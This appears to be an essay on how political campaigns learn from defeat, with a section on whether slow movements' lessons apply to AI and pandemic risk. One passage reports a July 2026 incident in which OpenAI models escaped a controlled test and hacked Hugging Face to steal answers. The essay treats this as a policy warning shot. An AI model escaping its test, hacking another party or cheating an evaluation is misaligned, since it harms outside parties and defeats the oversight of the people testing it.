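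Money predicted the results poorly. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%. One reason is that rich groups attract rich opponents, and they also often share a side with poor groups, which then win or lose with them. On 12 issues the side seeking change had far more resources than its opponents, and policy changed on five of them, about the same rate as in the whole sample. Baumgartner and colleagues add that existing policy may already reflect earlier wins by wealthy interests, which a study of changes would miss.

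The president's position mattered more. In their statistical model, defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, but only 29% if it was. Presidents may prefer fights they expect to win, so some of this difference probably reflects their choice of issues. Even so, a campaign that loses while the White House opposes it learns little about its own methods from the defeat.

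### What a loss says about the strategy

A simple calculation shows how much a campaign should learn from losing. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose campaigners think there is a 50% chance that their strategy is sound. A sound strategy wins each fight 30% of the time, and an unsound one wins 10% of the time. After one loss, the chance that the strategy is sound is

(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.44.

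One loss therefore lowers their confidence only from 50% to 44%, because both kinds of strategy usually lose. Three independent losses lower it to 32%, and it takes nine in a row to bring it below 10%. A single win raises it from 50% to 75%, so they learn much more from a win than from a loss.

The losses have to be independent for this to work. If the same governor vetoes the same bill three times for the same reason, the second and third vetoes add almost no evidence.

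Campaigners can learn more from how they lost a fight than from the fact that they lost it, for example if they can tell close losses from heavy ones and a sound strategy produces more of the close ones.

| Result | How often, if the strategy is sound | How often, if it is unsound | Chance that it is sound, given this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Close loss | 35% | 15% | 70% |
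| Heavy loss | 35% | 75% | 32% |

In this example, a close loss should make campaigners more confident than before the fight. One heavy loss lowers their confidence as much as three losses they know nothing else about.

The recorded vote is not always a good measure of how close a fight was, since legislators sometimes switch once they know the result, as Ted Cruz did in the 99–1 vote on state AI laws. It helps to know who changed sides and when. Suppose a bill fails by three votes. If three supporters turned against it after an advertisement attacked one clause, the campaigners may only need to rewrite the clause or answer the advertisement sooner. If the campaigners had counted on three legislators who never had a reason to vote yes, their strategy was wrong. If a snowstorm kept three supporters at home, the campaigners could reasonably try the same plan again.

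American farm groups that wanted to sell food to Cuba had a problem with their strategy. They testified regularly, met legislators and had their bill reintroduced in every Congress from 2001, but never came close to passing it. Better testimony would not have helped, because neither party's presidents would challenge the Cuban-Americans who opposed any help for Fidel Castro's government. Those voters were an important group in Florida, which could decide a presidential election.

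Luck played a larger part in a dispute over mining waste. In 1997 the Interior Department's top lawyer limited the amount of land that a mine could use for processing ore, a decision environmentalists welcomed. George W. Bush's appointees withdrew the policy after he won the 2000 presidential election by 537 votes in Florida. Environmental lobbyists could hardly have foreseen that margin, but they could have known that a new administration could reverse a department's legal opinion, so their strategy may have relied too much on luck as well as being unlucky.

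### How losers explain defeat

*Losers' Conspiracy* (Miller, Farhart and Saunders, 2026) argues that people who lose elections look for an explanation that protects their self-esteem and tells them how to avoid losing again. These aims can conflict, because the most useful explanation may be that they made a mistake.

The political scientist Karen Beckwith found five kinds of story in accounts of defeat, mostly from labour disputes. Eschle (2018), in *Troubling Stories of the End of Occupy*, summarises them:

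- **A lesson:** activists discuss their mistakes and plan to do something differently next time.
- **Defiant survival:** they have had a setback but will carry on.
- **The good fight:** they lost politically but were morally right.
- **Cheating:** their opponents broke the rules. This story hides the activists' own mistakes and makes it harder to try again.
- **Betrayal:** people on their own side caused the defeat. Trust breaks down, and the movement may effectively end.

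Beckwith's categories are mainly about whether people will try again, not whether their explanation of the defeat is true. Blaming opponents can be accurate, since they do sometimes cheat, and it does not always discourage people. Carrie Chapman Catt blamed liquor money and weak election law for the suffrage defeats of 1915, and New York's suffragists won two years later.

Writers sympathetic to the Occupy protests of 2011, in which people camped in public squares to oppose economic inequality, mostly blamed the police, hostile governments and bad weather for the end of the camps. But the participants in Occupy Glasgow whom Eschle interviewed blamed other campers. One said she had warned them about violence, and that they had not listened even after a woman was raped there. Eschle spoke to only a few people, who volunteered and were all feminists or their allies, so they may not represent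 the camp. But someone who blamed only the police, governments and weather could set up another camp with the same dangers.

Movements may also prefer to blame outside conditions because it is less embarrassing. Climate campaigners preparing for the 2015 Paris summit were influenced most by an account that blamed the United Nations process for their defeat in Copenhagen, and paid much less attention to accounts that blamed the movement's own weaknesses. Governments were by then writing national climate pledges, which gave campaigners a new target. De Moor and Wahlström found no campaign to influence those pledges among the coalitions they studied, although they could not say whether one would have succeeded.

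### The Democrats after 2016

A party that can't agree on why it lost may choose whatever seems safest. Democrats blamed Hillary Clinton's defeat by Donald Trump in 2016 on her campaign, her policies, sexism, racism, Russian interference, the FBI director James Comey and her rival Bernie Sanders. Each explanation called for a different response. If moderate white men had left the party, it might avoid nominating a woman or a person of colour, but if minority turnout had been too low, it might prefer to nominate one.

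Masket argues in *Learning from Loss* that this disagreement led many Democrats to settle on a moderate white man for 2020. He found that many activists, donors and party leaders had chosen Joe Biden before anyone voted, largely because they were afraid of repeating 2016. Biden's nomination looked like a late rescue only because he did badly in the first contests and then recovered quickly. He beat Trump, but this does not show that another Democrat would have lost.

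One popular explanation for Clinton's defeat in 2016 was that she made no campaign stops in Wisconsin that autumn. Polls had put her about five points ahead there, so a visit would have looked like a waste of time. But she also lost Pennsylvania by about a point, the same margin as in Wisconsin, despite an enormous campaign there. Masket concludes that visits to Wisconsin would probably not have saved her. She might have lost Pennsylvania by more without the effort, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is stronger evidence than the Wisconsin result alone.

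### Two attempts at health reform

Democrats had faced a similar problem after President Bill Clinton failed to reform health insurance in 1993–94. He put Hillary Clinton in charge of a task force that worked largely in private and produced a bill of more than 1,300 pages. Insurers paid for advertisements in which a couple called Harry and Louise worried about losing their choice of health plan. Democratic leaders gave up in September 1994 without a final vote in either chamber, and their party lost control of both that November.

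President Barack Obama tried again in 2009. Several of his advisers, including his chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, had lived through the first attempt and tried to avoid repeating it.

| Lesson from 1994 | What Democrats did in 2009–10 | Benefit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not write the bill in the White House | Left most of the drafting to Congress | Legislators had a stake in the bill | Months of delay |
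| Do not let the industry unite against the bill | Made deals with drug companies and hospitals | Drug companies paid for advertisements in favor of reform | Medicare still could not negotiate drug prices |
| Reassure people who already have insurance | Promised that people could keep plans they liked | The bill seemed less threatening | Millions received cancellation notices in 2013 |

The deals with industry are the lesson most likely to have helped, because they visibly changed what some former opponents did. The actors who had played Harry and Louise appeared in a 2009 advertisement for reform, which the drug companies' trade association helped to pay for. But insurers later financed advertisements against the bill. Medicare did not get the power to negotiate drug prices until 2022.

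Leaving the bill to Congress was a riskier correction. Clinton's advisers had involved legislators too little in the drafting, but by handing the drafting over, Obama's advisers gave up much of their control over the timetable. The chair of the Senate Finance Committee spent the summer of 2009 negotiating with three Republicans, all of whom eventually voted no. The Senate passed the bill on December 24 with exactly the 60 votes it needed. Twenty-six days later, the Democrats lost their sixtieth seat when a Republican won a special election in Massachusetts.

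If the Senate had taken another month, the bill might well have died, and deference to Congress might now be the standard explanation for its failure. Democrats over-learned from their first attempt, correcting the old mistake so thoroughly that they nearly failed for the opposite reason. They also held at most 57 Senate seats during that attempt, so their larger majority the second time may have mattered more than anything they learned.

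### Finding out why a fight was lost

Campaigners can avoid some of these arguments by writing down what they expect before a fight. Suppose a group wants Congress to pass a bill requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. It might write that it has a 25% chance of winning, that two named Republicans on the committee will support the bill, and that a loss will still count as progress if four new members sponsor the bill the next year. If the two Republicans vote no, the group knows to examine why it expected their support.

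An evaluator who commented in the Stanford Social Innovation Review described helping clients set out how they expect change to happen, then check later which assumption was wrong. *Assessing Advocacy*, also in the Review, lists nine conditions for judging a campaign, including effective champions and favourable timing. A group could score itself on these before a fight and again afterwards. Targets set in advance also make it easier to judge claims like Brad Carson's that Alex Bores's defeat was a strategic victory.

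The next step is to ask opponents and undecided officials why they acted as they did. Supporters of SB 1047 disagreed about whether Governor Newsom's stated objections were sincere, and they could not settle this by talking to each other. Baumgartner and colleagues tried to interview a leading representative of each side on every issue, and they usually knew who was involved after two or three interviews. Motives are harder to establish, because an official may give a polite reason instead of the real one. It helps to ask several people separately and compare their answers with what they said before the vote. Undecided officials may also be hard to find, since most of the officials whom people named as important already had a preferred side.

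Where possible, campaigners should change one thing at a time. Movements often try something new after losing, as McCammon found with the suffrage parades, so campaigners may credit a new slogan for an improvement that came only from better luck.

A campaign that gets one vote every two years can't test its ideas separately, and sometimes several parts of a plan have to change together, as when a new arena requires new allies and a new bill. But a movement that works in several states could use the same bill in all of them and try a new message in only half, preferably chosen at random. Advertisements are easier to test because a group can run them only in randomly chosen districts. Such a test measures whether people changed their minds, but that may not be enough to pass a law.

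### Judging campaigners by more than their results

Donors must decide whether to keep paying for a campaign that has lost. Levine's *how to evaluate advocacy* contrasts the long campaign for health reform, which had produced a major law, with the campaign against global warming, which had "fizzled for now". Congress passed a large climate law in 2022 and repealed much of it in 2025, so a donor would have reached a different verdict about the climate campaign in almost every decade.

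Teles and Schmitt (2011), in *The elusive craft of evaluating advocacy*, advise donors to judge the people and organisations they fund instead of single campaigns. They suggest asking whether an organisation can plan, has useful connections and adapts when conditions change. They also recommend spreading money over many bets and judging the total return over as long a period as possible. They think evaluating advocates depends on trained judgment, and that the methods used to evaluate public services will identify few best practices in politics.

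Teles and Schmitt's advice fits the evidence that little can be learned from a single loss, but it could also be used to excuse repeated failure. An organisation can always describe its latest defeat as a chance to adapt, and a donor who likes its staff may believe it. A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review disagreed with Teles and Schmitt and argued for more rigorous measurement.

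Funding several campaigns partly answers the objection, because many results together are stronger evidence than one. Suppose a donor pays for ten independent campaigns that use the same strategy, with the winning chances from the earlier example. The chance that all ten lose is about 3% if the strategy is sound and 35% if it is unsound. Ten losses would therefore lower a donor's confidence in the strategy from 50% to about 7%, and no story about adaptation should easily outweigh that evidence.

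Few donors will have ten independent cases, since one national election can cause all of them to fail. They can still ask to see the predictions an organisation wrote down before its last few campaigns. An organisation that adapts well should be able to name predictions that were wrong and say what it changed in response. If it expected to win every time and still expects to win the next one, it probably hasn't learned much.

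## Do lessons from slow movements hold when time may be short?

People can use what they learn from a defeat only if they get another chance. American women met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848 to demand the vote, and the Nineteenth Amendment came 72 years later. Suffragists lost many votes in between, but none of those defeats ended their campaign. Campaigners against existential risk can also recover from lost votes, but not from the catastrophe itself, and they do not know how many years they have to prevent it.

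This is why Bostrom rules out trial and error with the danger itself. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, adds that one success would not be enough, because humanity must avoid such a catastrophe for its entire future. Campaigners can still use trial and error on their slogans, bills and candidates if they have enough time.

### How long a campaign can take

If the chance of catastrophe is h in every year, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − h)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the 72 years of the suffrage campaign and to the 11 years between the state marriage bans of 2004 and the Supreme Court's ruling for same-sex marriage. The yearly risks are only illustrations.

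| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of lasting 11 years | Chance of lasting 72 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 87% |
| 1% | 90% | 48% |
| 3% | 72% | 11% |

Ord's guess of a 1 in 6 chance over the next century is about 0.18% a year, close to the top row of the table. Evan Hubinger's estimate for AI, more than 10% within a decade, is at least 1% a year. If Ord's figure is right, a campaign as slow as the suffragists' would probably have time to succeed. At 3% a year, catastrophe would come before most such campaigns succeeded.

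Nobody knows which row is right. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Can big government fend off human extinction* (2020) objects that Ord claims "knowledge he cannot have" when he gives a number for the risk. Confident experts have been wrong before. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped shape early American nuclear strategy, was reportedly "absolutely certain" that a nuclear war would come and kill everyone.

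The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year. The risk from AI might rise as systems improve, then fall if researchers learn to control them. If most of the danger comes in the next few years, a 72-year campaign is too slow even if the average risk over a century is low.

### Quick wins or bold attempts

Urgency might seem to favour whatever can pass soonest, but that depends on how much a quick win reduces the danger. Suppose the yearly risk is 3%, so humanity has a 22% chance of lasting 50 years if nothing changes. Campaigners can choose between two plans, again with invented numbers:

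- **A modest law** is certain to pass in two years and cuts the yearly risk by a tenth. The chance of lasting 50 years rises to 25%.
- **A strong treaty** takes 15 years and has only a 50% chance of success, but would cut the yearly risk by nine tenths. The chance of lasting 50 years rises to 39%.

The modest law would have to cut the risk by about 40% to match the treaty. But if nearly all the danger falls in the next ten years, the treaty will come too late, and even a small early cut is better. Two people can therefore agree that the matter is urgent and still choose opposite plans. A law that slows development might both reduce the early risk and give negotiators more years to finish the treaty.

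Haste can also create opponents who outlast the emergency. During COVID-19, American officials closed schools and businesses with little time to persuade anyone. In 2023, 19 Republicans in Congress opposed a vote on renewing the country's main preparedness law unless it included reforms to restrain "tyrannical, incompetent and largely unchecked public health bureaucrats", according to Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2024). Funding under the law expired less than two months later. Officials might have made fewer enemies if they had moved more slowly, but more people could have died.

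### Windows and accidents

The pace of political change varies, so a short time may still be enough. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major changes happen during "policy windows", when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood is favourable. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, points out that these windows are brief and unpredictable, so groups that have prepared their proposals and contacts have the most influence. Kingdon's theory is hard to test, because after any failure one can usually find a missing condition.

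Many people expect a serious accident to make AI laws easier to pass. They can point to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Less than a year later, Congress passed a law that put billions of dollars into American education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled, according to *Warning shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Sputnik is famous partly because the response to it was so large. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, looked at 85 countries. They counted each country's floods, storms and other natural disasters from 2007 to 2011, compared the damage with that country's past, and checked whether its policies for reducing disaster risk improved over the following years. Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters improved their policies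 no more than the others, and if anything slightly less.

Governments rated their own progress, which makes the measure unreliable. An average can also hide exceptions. Chile and Japan both had unusually severe disasters, but Chile reported a large improvement and Japan almost none. Still, the study is better evidence than a few famous examples, because it includes the disasters after which nothing changed.

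A race between rivals makes a useful response to an accident even less certain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build human-level AI in which the winner takes nearly everything. A disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so an accident that makes both more afraid gives neither a reason to slow down. A developer that trusts itself more than its rival may even speed up in response. In this model, an accident helps only if it leads governments to change the incentives, for example by making developers pay for the harm they cause.

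Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* gives further reasons not to rely on an accident. Safeguards may prevent the small harms that would have served as warnings, and near-misses rarely make the news. Investigators may take months to discover that AI helped with a cyberattack or an outbreak, by which time legislators have turned to other issues. The first accident to get attention might also involve faked videos or lost jobs, and politicians would then settle their positions on AI before anyone asked them about catastrophe.

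### The pandemic money that never came

COVID-19 suggests that a disaster is not enough to produce prevention. The Institute for Progress' *Preventing Pandemics Requires Funding* (2022) estimated that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. It argued that even if such a pandemic comes only once a century, it would be worth spending up to $160 billion a year to prevent the next one. That figure is too high, because no programme could be sure of preventing the whole loss. But a programme that removed only a tenth of the risk would still be worth $16 billion a year, more than twice the yearly cost of President Biden's ten-year, $65 billion plan.

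The White House first sought $30 billion for pandemic preparedness in Biden's social spending bill, then a $15 billion "down payment" on the full plan, according to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*. KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021) shows that the House bill began with $15.8 billion for preparedness and had only $3 billion by November 2021. This was an 81% cut, in a bill that had shrunk by half overall. Senator Joe Manchin then refused to support the bill, and it failed.

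Losing Manchin's vote was partly bad luck for the advocates, but even with it they would have got less than a twentieth of what the plan called for. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told The Hill that pandemic preparedness had less organised advocacy than other causes and that Congress might be "suffering from amnesia". Sam Bankman-Fried, who had lobbied for the money with his brother Gabe, saw little active resistance. In a Puck article quoted by Election Law Blog, he said that "the default for everything is inaction".

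In March 2022, Biden asked for even more, $88.2 billion over five years (White House, *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense*, 2022). That December, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a White House pandemic office and improved health data collection but provided no major new funding. Tom Frieden, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, welcomed it but worried that people would think Congress had "checked that box" (Axios, *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews*, 2022). Republicans answered requests for more COVID money by saying that earlier bills had already provided billions.

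After the 2021 defeat, the Bankman-Frieds turned to backing candidates such as Carrick Flynn and funding a California ballot measure for an extra 0.75% tax on incomes above $5 million for ten years. Half the money would have gone to a new institute for detecting dangerous viruses, and the rest to public health agencies and safer school buildings. The ballot campaign had $22 million, about half of it from Bankman-Fried's trading firm and the rest from Open Philanthropy, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's foundation.

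Governor Newsom did not want to share the 2022 ballot with a tax increase, so the organisers deliberately submitted their signatures one day late, which moved the measure to 2024. KFF Health News' *California’s Public Health Tax Is Dead for the Year* reports that they also hoped for a stronger economy and higher turnout. Four months later, Sam Bankman-Fried's companies collapsed. By the end of 2023 the campaign had $78 left, according to *The Last Trace of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Political Ambitions* (2024), and the measure never went to a vote.

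The delay was a reasonable tactic, and the measure might well have lost in 2022, when Newsom helped to defeat another tax on the rich. But the organisers acted as if public concern and their donor's fortune would last another two years. Max Henderson, who led the campaign, later said of the pandemic, "I think we all want to forget." In March 2024 Congress took back $4.3 billion of COVID funding (Axios, 2024).

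The pandemic did lead to enormous spending on vaccines and relief. Nohrstedt and colleagues cite earlier research finding that countries with frequent disasters spent on recovery at the expense of prevention, and the American response fits that pattern. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) quotes Ord as saying that people learn by trial and error only while they can "still feel the sting". COVID-19 suggests that the sting can fade within about two years, even after a disaster that killed more than a million Americans.

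### The AI accident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to steal its answers. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether this was the "Three Mile Island for AI" that some experts thought governments needed. Two days after the disclosure, members of Congress proposed one bill to let federal authorities halt AI models and another to require independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

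The incident drew national attention although nobody died, which seems to contradict Leicht on near-misses. But it supports his warning that people may draw the wrong lessons, or at least different ones. Some experts wanted binding safety rules and outside audits. Hugging Face's chief executive wanted more open models without restrictions, because American models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack and the staff had used a Chinese one instead. Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models.

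Two months later, Congress was still far from agreement and President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). IAPP reports that people close to the bipartisan Senate talks said Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was the main reason for the talks. OpenAI also endorsed some state bills it had not supported before. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, attributed this to a recent jump in what AI could do.

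*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three serious bills by December 4. Each would set up a regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. But most provisions of the strongest bill, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If the risk of catastrophe were 3% a year, the risk during that wait would be about 4.5%. Congress took almost a year to pass its education law after Sputnik, so it is too early to call the response to the July accident a failure.

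Campaigners can prepare for the next accident without knowing when it will come. *You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, recommends a detailed plan for each likely crisis, because officials will have no time to think once one begins. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government adopted intelligence reforms that earlier reports had proposed, but it also went to war with Iraq. The post warns that a group that announces a crisis too soon will "poison the well" for others. Some readers thought the opportunity had already arrived and that advocates should push for laws now.

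Preparing for an accident is also different from hoping for one. Another post, *Warning shots*, calls this hope "grim" because it means wanting people to get hurt. It argues that concern about AI has grown so fast since early 2026 that a disaster may not be needed.

### People not yet born and disasters that never happen

Most of the people who would benefit from preventing extinction do not exist yet, so they cannot campaign for themselves, as suffragists did by marching for the vote and gay couples did by explaining on television why they wanted to marry. They also cannot vote, give money or punish a politician who breaks a promise. Ord thinks they may be even less able to protect themselves than the poorest people alive today. Campaigners can appeal to living people, who would also die in a catastrophe, but voters who care mainly about their own lifetimes may accept a small yearly risk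 that adds up over centuries.

Success in preventing a catastrophe is also invisible. A woman who voted in 1920 could see that the suffrage campaign had worked, but if a law prevents an engineered pandemic, nobody will know which pandemic it prevented, and opponents can say that the danger was never real. Campaigners cannot be sure that the law worked either, so they may learn as little from their wins as from their losses. At best, they can measure something observable, such as how many orders for dangerous DNA a screening rule stops.

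### What nuclear and environmental campaigners managed anyway

Earlier campaigners faced these conditions too and still won some protections. Antinuclear campaigners helped win the test ban, even though a nuclear war would have allowed no second attempt and no one can point to a war they prevented. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although much of the benefit would go to later generations.

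In both cases, though, campaigners could point to a harm that was already measurable. Parents worried about radioactive strontium in milk, and scientists could see the ozone layer thinning. Humanity could also have survived ozone loss, so governments had a chance to correct a weak first treaty. Campaigners against AI or engineered pandemics may do better if they find a similar early sign of danger and a rule that reduces it.

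The nuclear record is also a poor guide to how long it is safe to wait. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, and on the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to launch it. But the group's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard, and he refused. The test ban followed ten months later. If Arkhipov had been on another submarine, a nuclear war might have prevented the treaty and perhaps left no historians to study the campaign for it.
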